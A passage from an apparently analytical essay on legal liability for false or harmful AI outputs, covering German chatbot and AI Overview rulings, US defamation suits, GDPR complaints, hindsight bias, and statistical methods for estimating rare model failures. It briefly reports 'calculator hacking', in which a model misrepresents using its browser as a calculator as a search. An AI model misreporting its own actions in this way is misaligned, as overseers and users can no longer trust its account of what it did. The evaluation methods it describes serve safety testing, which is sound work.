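A higher court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026 in a case about a cosmetic clinic, Aesthetify. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a consumer association asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists. In three answers, the chatbot gave them three different specialist titles. The doctors held none of these titles, two of which do not exist.

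Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, and that the contractor who built it had trained it only on correct text from the clinic. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that the clinic used to talk to customers. It reasoned that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for its answers, since the clinic easily stopped the false claims after the association complained. CMS notes that the ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

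The Hamm judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable care. Patients considering cosmetic surgery will obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the clinic should have anticipated the question and made sure the chatbot answered it correctly before launch. The judges did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. Their reasoning therefore applies better to a predictable question than to a harmful reply that comes up once in 10 million.

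### Three searches in Munich

The most detailed German ruling concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided the case on 28 May 2026. A publisher and its subsidiary relied on three searches that combined the publisher's name with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "fraud scheme". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to anyone who typed the name.

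- On 20 January, the overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It accused the company of luring people into subscriptions and of changing its name to avoid being traced.
- On 26 January, the overview again began with "yes", but made partly different accusations. It said that customers received unexpected invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls.
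- On 10 February, the overview was similar in its main points to the earlier ones.

The publisher's lawyers had written to Google on 2 February, before the last search. Google replied the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referring them to an online form. The lawyers filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By then searches were producing different summaries, including one that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

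Google argued that it was only displaying content from other people's websites. Under German case law, a search engine generally has to act on a link only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges held that this rule did not cover the overviews, because Google's AI had generated new text with its own structure and conclusions. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other company named in the overview. The source listed for the accusations was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

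The publisher had nobody else to sue, since no website had made the false statements. The judges also reasoned that Google alone controlled the algorithms and could have compared each overview with its sources. They saw no need to give overviews the special protection that search engines have, because people can navigate the internet without overviews. Google said that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but provided no evidence.

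Google also argued that users know they should check AI summaries against the links. The judges answered that the overview read as a complete statement, with no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that Google could hardly promote a summary as useful if readers had to check every source. The Hamm court had likewise refused to assume that consumers distrust chatbots. It thought many trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

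The court refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency, because the claim would not damage the publisher's reputation much and the publisher had not shown it to be false. The court also refused to ban an accusation that appeared in neither of the overviews it was considering. The order still covers eight kinds of claim about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. For each violation, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000, or its managers face up to six months in detention.

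The injunction is preliminary. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in June 2026 that Google could appeal and that no higher court had confirmed the ruling. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the injunction as in force.

Other German courts have been less willing to rule against Google. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but found that the overview at issue, about a medical procedure, was not false when read in full. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports the court's reasoning that users understand such summaries as drawn from other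 websites, while the search engine only provides the technical framework. Grünecker finds this view closer to how AI search works. But it poorly describes the Munich overviews, whose worst claims came from none of the websites they cited.

### How much depends on the remedy?

The Georgia and German rulings differ in large part because Walters sued for money, whereas the German claimants mainly wanted the statements to stop. (The only payment at issue in the Aesthetify case was €260 for the cost of a warning letter.) Under the German Civil Code, a court can order someone to stop an unlawful interference even if they were not at fault, but damages generally require intent or negligence. If the Munich publisher sued Google for lost sales, the judges would probably have to consider Google's precautions, as the Georgia court considered OpenAI's.

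The difference makes sense because an order to stop making a false statement takes nothing from the company that it was entitled to keep. There is therefore less need to show that the company deserves the order. Making it pay for a loss is a heavier burden. Suppose A's model falsely accuses a teacher of theft even though A took every reasonable precaution. The teacher has a strong claim to have the accusation stopped, but it is much less obvious that A should also pay the teacher's lost salary.

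But the remedy explains only part of the difference between the two rulings. The Georgia court held that the reply had no defamatory meaning, which would have defeated a request for an injunction too. It asked how someone with Riehl's knowledge would have read the reply, while the Munich judges asked how an ordinary user would. That difference is partly due to the remedy, because an injunction concerns future readers, most of whom will know less than Riehl did. But the courts also disagreed about how much a warning should protect the company.

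American law also makes injunctions harder to get. Courts have traditionally refused to ban defamatory speech in advance, although many will now forbid someone from repeating a statement after a final ruling that it is false. The Munich publisher got its order about four months after the first search.

To grant an injunction, a German court has to find a risk that the interference will recur, and it normally presumes one from the first violation. Google pointed out that its overviews varied and that the disputed ones no longer appeared. The judges answered that, given the algorithms involved, nobody could reliably rule out their return, and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they reappeared. The court thus treated variation between outputs as a reason to keep the order in place, though variation could also have suggested that the publisher had simply been unlucky.

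Developer B's system is identical to A's, so if A's model has accused the teacher of theft, B's is just as likely to do so when someone asks the same question. German law also allows an injunction against someone whose conduct gives reason to fear a first interference, so in principle the teacher could seek one against B before its model makes the accusation. But the teacher would have to show a serious and concrete threat, without the presumption that applies to A, and a remote chance would probably not be enough. In practice, then, an injunction meant to control a risk depends heavily on which developer's model happened to make the statement first.

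### Ordering a sampling system not to repeat itself

A newspaper can comply with an injunction by telling its editors not to print a sentence again. Google has to prevent its system from producing a claim in answer to searches that nobody has typed yet, even though the web pages the system draws on may change and Google regularly replaces its models. Setting the temperature to zero would not guarantee compliance, because a slightly different search could still produce the claim.

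Blocking particular wording is the simplest method, but it achieves little. A filter built from the first of the two January overviews would have missed the accusation about phone calls in the second. German courts also generally read an injunction as covering statements with the same substance in different words, so a filter has to recognize the meaning of a claim.

A developer could use another model to check each reply for the forbidden claim. Suppose the claim would appear in 1% of summaries about the publisher, and the checking model catches 99% of these. The claim then gets through once in 10,000 summaries. If people see 10,000 of these summaries in a year, Google should expect about one violation. To bring the chance of any violation that year below 1%, it would have to reduce the rate to about one in a million.

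It could instead switch off the overviews for any search that names the publisher. This would remove nearly all of the risk, and users would lose little because they would still get the ordinary search results. The equivalent for a general chatbot is to refuse to discuss the person. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. A block like this prevents true statements as well as false ones, and it affects everyone who shares the name.

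Aesthetify faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. It instructed its chatbot to give neutral answers to questions about specialists and added a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. The clinic had also employed doctors who did hold specialist titles, and the chatbot could no longer mention those titles. Because the filter blocked only one word, the chatbot could still make a similar claim in other words.

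If a forbidden claim appears again, Google would not automatically have to pay a fine. The fine goes to the state and is partly a punishment, so Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1966 that it requires fault. The Hamm order expressly limits the fine against Aesthetify to culpable violations. Negligence is enough to establish fault, so a court would ask whether Google had done what it reasonably could to prevent a repeat.

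The Munich court could issue its order without finding that Google was careless, but a court would need to find carelessness before fining the company for breaking the order. By then the court would know which claim is at issue and which searches produce it, so it could judge Google's precautions much more precisely than anyone could have before release. If Google had relied on a filter that failed once in 10,000 times, the court might well ask why the company had not switched off the overviews for the publisher's name.

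### When the company already knew

American plaintiffs who warn a company about a false output may be able to prove fault, which Walters could not do. The activist Robby Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He complained again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He then sued over 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Some falsely described him as accused of sexual assault, and one said that he had shot a man in the leg.

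In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of a Delaware court denied Google's request to dismiss the suit on 24 July. The ruling allows Starbuck to start collecting evidence but does not decide whether he will win. At this stage, the judge had to accept his factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed. Adams did not know exactly what the letters to Google said, but thought they might have identified the same accusations and reached the people who could have stopped them.

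Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams declined to follow it for several reasons. The Georgia court had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, including evidence of which warnings Riehl saw. Delaware law does not require that the reader believed the accusation. Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the reply would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he had told Google in advance.

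Quinn Emanuel points out that courts usually judge a publisher's fault at the time of publication, so a later complaint comes too late to show fault. This is a serious obstacle for claims about a book already on sale, but a chatbot produces a new statement each time someone asks. A complaint about one reply therefore comes before later replies and gives the company a specific reason to expect false answers about that person. OpenAI could plausibly say that it could not have foreseen an invented accusation against Walters. Google would find it harder to say this about Starbuck if the letters contained what he claims.

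Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams was willing to accept, for now, that these statements might be true. But they came from the same system that Starbuck says invents facts. A chatbot does not normally have access to a count of its own conversations, so Google's records would be far better evidence.

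Those records will matter because the harm to someone's reputation depends on how many people read the accusation. Inforrm notes that outputs can vary considerably between users even when their prompts are similar, which makes the size of the audience hard to establish. If the logs no longer exist, an expert could estimate it by asking the model the same questions many times. For example, if 5,000 people asked about Starbuck and 2% of the test replies contained an accusation, the estimate would be about 100 readers. A claim that began with particular replies would then depend on an estimate of how often the model produces such accusations.

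Starbuck had earlier sued Meta on similar grounds over its chatbot. They settled in August 2025, with Meta reportedly agreeing to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. It sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices, and cited sources that did not support the claim. The company says that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it is seeking between $110 million and $210 million. A federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026, and it was still awaiting trial the following month, according to Quinn Emanuel. The case may let a court decide what a developer owes when ordinary readers believe a false output and act on it.

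### Accurate on average, wrong about one person

European data protection law gives individuals another way to challenge a false output. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever processes the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccuracies. The regulation protects only individuals, so the Munich publisher could not use it.

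noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna, has brought two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The reply described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. It mixed this invention with correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

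OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT is right about most people and warns users that it can make mistakes. noyb holds that neither point helps a person ChatGPT gets wrong. Only a tiny share of prompts ask about any one private individual. Suppose that 20 out of a billion prompts ask about Holmen, and that half of the replies call him a murderer. Those replies would add only one in 100 million to the overall failure probability, but anyone who asked ChatGPT about him would have a 50% chance of reading that he killed his children.

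A developer can use the output distribution to answer this complaint too, but it has to use the distribution for prompts about that person. This makes the duty to take reasonable steps easier to apply. Nobody can check in advance what a model will say about every private citizen, but once Holmen complains, OpenAI can ask the model about him thousands of times and measure how often it repeats the accusation.

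noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, adjust its model and pay a fine. As with the German injunctions, an order to correct the data would not depend on whether OpenAI had been careless. A fine would, because the European Court of Justice held in 2023 that authorities may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach.

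## What does one harmful output show about the system?

Actual harm is evidence of how probable harm was, so it matters even to someone who thinks developers should answer only for that probability. Courts and customers rarely know how often a system fails, but a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to hurt somebody, so an injury should make them more suspicious of the system. How much more suspicious they should be depends on how many replies the system gave and how the harmful one was discovered.

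### Results as clues to fault

Norvin Richards and several other philosophers use this idea to explain why moral luck seems to exist. We seldom know exactly what a would-be murderer intended, or how committed they were to the plan. Success is some evidence of a serious commitment, so we judge the successful murderer more harshly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "epistemic argument". If we knew that two would-be murderers had the same intentions and commitment, we would no longer be inclined to treat them differently.

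Suppose we know only that developer A's system recommended a dangerous dose and that developer B's has hurt nobody. That is a reason to suspect that A was less careful. The reason disappears once we learn that the two systems and their testing were identical. The accident is still evidence, but it is now equally evidence about B's system. If we conclude from it that A skipped a test, we should conclude that B skipped it too.

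The argument cannot justify treating A worse than B when the probability of failure is known. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, gives the example of a father who looks after his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette. He has a 52.6% chance of losing, and a court can't learn from the result of the spin whether the bet was prudent. If everyone agrees that A's failure probability was 1 in 10 million, we learn nothing new from the dangerous dose about the risk A took. Anyone who still blames A more than B needs a different argument, such as Michael Moore's claim that results matter in themselves.

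### Working out the update

In practice the probability is usually unknown. Suppose that a careful developer's system has a failure probability of 1 in 100 million, that a careless developer's has one of 1 in a million, and that 10% of developers are careless. One developer's system gives a million replies, and exactly one is harmful. A careless system has a 37% chance of producing exactly one harmful reply in a million, and a careful system has a chance of just under 1%. Bayes's rule combines these figures with the starting odds:

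odds of carelessness afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if careless ÷ chance of the evidence if careful).

The initial odds that the developer is careless are 1 to 9, and the evidence is about 37 times as likely if the developer is careless. This raises the odds to about 37 to 9, a probability of about 80%. If none of the million replies is harmful, the probability of carelessness instead falls from 10% to about 4%. A clean record is weaker evidence because even a careless developer's system has a 37% chance of producing one.

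The 80% depends heavily on the starting figure. The same reply raises the probability to 27% if only 1% of developers are careless, and to 97% if half are. *Hindsight Evidence* reports that legal scholars disagree about where a judge or jury should start. Richard Posner and Edward Cheng favour even odds, as a mark of impartiality. Richard Friedman, writing about criminal trials, would start from how common the wrong is in the population, and *Hindsight Evidence* would extend this approach to civil cases. That is hard with AI developers because nobody has a good figure for how many are careless, so a court that relied on one reply would depend largely on its own guess.

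The amount of traffic matters even more. Over a billion replies, a careful system should produce about 10 harmful ones and a careless system about 1,000. Both are almost certain to produce at least one, so learning that one occurred leaves the probability of carelessness at 10%. A full count would show which kind of system it is, because 12 harmful replies would almost certainly come from a careful system and 950 from a careless one.

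It also matters how someone found the reply. If an auditor draws one reply at random from the billion and it is harmful, that is strong evidence of carelessness, because a careless system is 100 times as likely to produce that result. The probability that the system is careless rises to 92%. If a newspaper asks readers to send in the worst reply they have ever received, it will get a harmful one whether or not the system is careless.

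### When an accident speaks for itself

Negligence law allows a similar inference. *Res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that helped the waitress Gladys Escola, goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a building onto a passer-by. The current American Restatement lets a jury find negligence when an accident is of a kind that usually happens because someone in the defendant's position was careless. The injured person does not have to identify the careless act.

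*Hindsight Evidence* justifies the rule by comparing how often careful and careless people cause a given accident. A careful surgical team almost never leaves a sponge inside a patient, so a forgotten sponge is strong evidence of carelessness. A fatal heart attack after surgery is a worse outcome but weaker evidence, because its rates after careful and careless treatment are more similar. Likewise, the fact that an AI's reply caused a death does not by itself prove that the developer was careless.

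The rule has a problem when one defendant serves an enormous number of people. Suppose ten developers each have a system that gives a billion replies, and only one developer is careless. Its system produces about 1,000 harmful replies, and the other nine systems produce about 90 in total. Because 92% of the harmful replies come from the careless developer, a harmful reply looks like the type of accident that ordinarily results from negligence. If every injured customer sued and the courts always inferred negligence, the courts would be right in 92% of the cases, but they would find all ten developers negligent and be wrong about nine of them. This problem rarely arises with drivers. Few drivers cause more than one or two accidents, so a rule that is right about most accidents is also right about most of the drivers involved.

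For a heavily used system, then, a harmful reply supports an inference of carelessness only if something besides its existence suggests it. The number of harmful replies could do so, and so could the content of the reply. If a model gives the adult dose whenever someone asks about a baby, almost any test of medical questions would have caught the error, so the reply suggests carelessness much as a sponge left inside a surgical patient does. The inference is weaker if someone else may have caused the reply, such as a user who tricked the model or a business that gave it bad instructions.

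The rule also brings out better evidence. It developed when injured people could not see a defendant's records, and it gave the defendant a reason to produce them. A's customer can now demand documents before trial, but A still understands its tests and logs far better than the customer. If a court is willing to infer carelessness from the reply, A has a strong incentive to explain those tests and logs.

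### What a developer can foresee afterwards

An outcome can improve later decisions, though not the one that led to it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, illustrate this with a deck of cards. You learn something by drawing a few cards if you do not know what proportion are red, but you learn nothing if you know the deck is ordinary and you put each card back.

Suppose a developer does not know which kind of system it has and, like everyone else, initially sees a 10% chance that its failure probability is 1 in a million. It expects 0.11 harmful replies in the first million. If exactly one occurs, it should expect 0.81 in the next million. If each harmful reply does $1 million of damage, the expected loss per million replies rises from $109,000 to about $807,000. Under Learned Hand's formula, a $300,000 safeguard that would stop all these replies was not required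 before the first one but is required afterward, so leaving it out could become negligent even though the system has not changed.

A developer that already knew its overall failure probability learns little about it from one harmful reply, just as someone drawing one card learns little about an ordinary deck. But the developer does learn which question produces the failure, as Google may have from Robby Starbuck's letters. This can make a precaution much easier, because the developer can correct the answers about one medicine instead of retraining the whole model. B's system is identical to A's, so if B hears about A's accident and does nothing, it cannot call the same reply unforeseeable a month later, even if none of its own customers has complained.

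### Judging a precaution after the harm

Bayes's rule describes how people should respond to an outcome, but they often respond too strongly. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), first published in 1975, describes experiments in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others made the same estimates after reading that one of the outcomes had happened. In all 24 comparisons, the average estimate for an outcome was higher among students who believed it had happened, typically by about 11 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the gap was still about 9 points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was.

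Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found a gap about as large as Fischhoff's, with average estimates of 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight bias affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing about a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge if a flood threatened. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Some students acted as planners before any flood, and 24% of them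 chose to hire the operator. The rest acted as jurors after a flood in the bridge's first winter, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. For about half of the jurors, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 56% of them found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning.

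It is rational to raise an estimate of flood risk somewhat after a flood. Many of the students put the yearly chance at either 5% or 15%. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely should, after a flood in the first winter, think 15% three times as likely as 5%. But the jurors were told to judge the risk from the information the city had when it decided, and they had heard the same evidence as the planners. The flood was new evidence about the river, but not about what the city had known. Real juries might behave differently, since these students decided alone and without instructions on the burden of proof.

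A jury deciding whether A should have bought a filter will likewise know that a customer took the wrong dose. Evidence of the measured failure probability may reduce hindsight bias. *Hindsight Evidence* cites work by Mark Kelman and colleagues, who found no such bias when people could easily calculate the original probability. However, people can know the odds and still judge a decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias.

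Baron and Hershey demonstrated this by telling participants all the relevant probabilities. In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. A physician's decision to perform heart surgery with an 8% risk of death scored 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no but still rated the successful decisions higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger effect.

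In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel on a scale from −30 to 30. Turning down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 when the gambler won and −6.5 when he lost. The epistemic argument cannot explain these ratings, because the students knew the odds and had no hidden carelessness to infer. The ratings don't support Moore's view of blame either, because the students were rating the quality of the gambler's thinking, which a later spin of the wheel could not change. The students most likely made a mistake, and a jury told A's exact failure probability could make the same one.

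### Which replies come to light

Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. Similarly, chatbot users post the shocking reply and not the thousands of dull ones. Suppose that 10% of systems are careless and that people report 1% of harmful replies. Over a billion replies, a careful system would receive 0.1 reports on average and a careless one 10. If the developer's complaints office has received exactly one report, the system is almost certainly careful, because a careless one would have received more. A journalist who knows only that there has been at least one report should put the chance of carelessness at 54%. The same report can therefore be evidence for or against carelessness, depending on whether we know it is the only one.

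The share of harmful replies that people report can also change. Once one story becomes famous, more users will recognize similar replies and complain, so reports may rise while the system stays the same. A screenshot of a harmful reply does not show how many times the user tried the prompt. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 500 attempts on average, someone who tries it 500 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

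### Running the prompt again

Investigators can give a model the same prompt thousands of times and count the harmful replies, whereas they can't repeat the sinking of the *Anna C* to see how often an unattended barge goes down. A few attempts can miss prompts that sometimes produce harmful replies. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small Qwen model 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first 5 times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The overall share of unsafe replies was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had produced none in five attempts, 16% produced at least one in the longer run. An automated judge labelled the replies and agreed with a human on only 80% of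 a sample, so some of these failures may be labelling errors.

A developer that reruns a disputed prompt five times and gets five safe answers has shown very little. If the prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 99.5% chance that all five answers will be safe. The chance of getting only safe answers is still 86% with 150 attempts, but it falls below 1% with 5,000.

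Rerunning the prompt would help a court interpret the dangerous dose. If A's model gives that dose in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the fault is stable, and A could have found it by asking the question a few times. If the dose never appears in 100,000 attempts, the customer probably received a very unlikely output, and the case for carelessness must rest on other evidence. But rerunning one prompt measures *p*(*x*), the chance of harm for that prompt, not the failure probability across all of A's traffic. The court would also need to know how many people ask similar questions and whether a careful developer would have thought to test them.

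Broadwater and Broadwater define a prompt's failure probability for a fixed model, fixed sampling settings and a fixed way of judging the replies. To reproduce those conditions, A would have to keep:

- the exact version of the model, and of any filter that checked its replies;
- the whole conversation, including instructions from the business that deployed the model and any documents or search results it read;
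- the temperature and other sampling settings.

The court would also have to define a dangerous dose before the test, or the two sides could argue over every borderline reply. If A has replaced the model and kept no copy, a new test will measure a different system.

Without such records, the court must rely on the single reply. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome deserves less weight when better evidence is available, and that a judge or jury may hold it against a party that relies on the outcome when that party should have better evidence. A customer who saved the whole conversation but shows the court only the last reply should expect some suspicion. It would be just as fair to count the missing records against A if A deleted them after learning of the injury.

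## How can a developer estimate the probability of a rare harmful output?

Before release, developer A has to estimate how often its model will produce a harmful reply across all the requests that customers might send. A court that already has a harmful reply can ask someone to run the same prompt again and count how often the harm recurs, but A has no such reply yet. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, as we supposed for A and B, a test of a few thousand prompts will almost certainly find no harmful replies.

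### What a clean test proves

The obvious method is to collect realistic prompts, take one reply to each and count the harmful replies. If *K* of *N* replies are harmful, the estimated failure probability is *K*/*N*. This estimate is not much use when *K* is zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". A model that has not failed yet might fail once in 10,000 replies or once in 10 billion.

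A clean test does set an upper limit. If replies fail independently, all *N* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

If all *N* replies in a test are clean, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*N*, because a higher *p* would have given the test less than a 5% chance of coming out clean. A needs about 3 million clean replies to show that *p* is below 1 in a million, and 30 million to show that it is below 1 in 10 million. That is 15 times as many replies as A expects to give its customers.

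A would also probably fail that test. If its true failure probability is 1 in 10 million, 30 million replies will contain three harmful ones on average, and the chance that they contain none is only 5%. A developer can be fairly confident of passing only if its model is much safer than the limit it wants to prove. At 1 in 100 million, for example, the chance of passing is 74%.

Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared a small open model before and after training it to write more secure code. Two thousand attempts with each version typically produced no failures. By the 3/*N* rule, both versions failed less than 0.15% of the time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had any effect. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had made a difference.

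Measuring a rate takes more samples than showing that it is below a limit. Ten failures in 10,000 replies suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. A tester who wants a typical error of 10% of the rate needs about 100 failures. For a failure that happens once in a billion replies, this means sampling about 100 billion replies, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

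### Replaying old conversations

These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what customers will send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, get realistic prompts from people's conversations with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of its rate after release. The developer can later run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

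OpenAI researchers tried this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a problem occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

A forecast can look accurate because little has changed. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with a naive forecast that every problem would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. Simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 problems, and its average score was no better. But it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 problems whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need warning of these larger changes, and the naive forecast cannot provide it because it always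 predicts no change.

The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the users had changed, so any gap between the simulation and real traffic had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without that source the biggest would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software, which it has since corrected.

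A better simulation would still not help much in estimating the probability of A's dangerous dose. OpenAI says its method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. The dose is 50 times rarer, at 1 in 10 million, so a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that one in 1,000 of A's conversations is about doses of medicine. If A replays 30,000 of these and finds no failures, the failure probability within this group is below 1 in 10,000, and the group contributes less than 1 in 10 million to the overall failure probability. A would have needed about 30 million replies to establish the same bound by sampling from all its traffic. But A has learned nothing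 about the other 99.9% of its traffic, so the smaller sample is enough only if A chose the right conversations to oversample.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

In importance sampling, the tester draws replies from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

For a given prompt *x*, let P(*y*) be the probability that the original model writes the reply *y*, and Q(*y*) the probability that the altered copy does. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The chance of a harmful reply from the original model is

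*p*(*x*) = Σ P(*y*) · *h*(*y*) = Σ Q(*y*) · [P(*y*)/Q(*y*)] · *h*(*y*),

where the sums run over all possible replies. The second sum only multiplies and divides each term by Q(*y*), so it has the same value. It is also the average of [P(*y*)/Q(*y*)] · *h*(*y*) over replies drawn from the altered copy. The ratio P(*y*)/Q(*y*) is the reply's weight. To estimate *p*(*x*), the tester draws some replies from the altered copy, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by the total number of draws.

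Suppose a tester draws ten replies. Five are harmless and count as zero. The other five are harmful and have weights of 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3 in 10,000. The weights total 10 in 10,000, and dividing by the ten replies gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Someone sampling from the original model would need about 10,000 replies to expect one harmful one.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered copy can produce every harmful reply the original can, but it may be badly wrong in any one test. Suppose the original model also gives a different kind of harmful reply once in 1,000 draws, and the altered copy gives it no more often. A test of ten draws will miss this reply 99% of the time, and the estimate will stay near 1 in 10,000 when the true figure is 11 in 10,000. In the other 1% of tests, the reply turns up with a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 10.

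Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the five open models and 313 harmful requests for which they had already sampled 10,000 replies each. Some requests produced a harmful reply only after thousands of samples. Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with the full counts, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful replies in the full sample, so it provides little evidence about failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

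A short test can also mislead someone about which of two systems is safer. In their counts, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B did when there were few draws per request, but to more of them after about 1,000 draws per request.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling estimates the risk of one prompt at a time, while A wants to know what will happen when customers send 2 million. Jones and colleagues try to answer this from the riskiest prompts in a much smaller test. They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability *p*(*x*), the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

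ψ = −ln(−ln *p*(*x*)).

A higher score means a riskier prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores there is often a straight-line relationship:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* prompts, the riskiest should lie roughly where the share is 1/*n*, so its score is about

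ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and its elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

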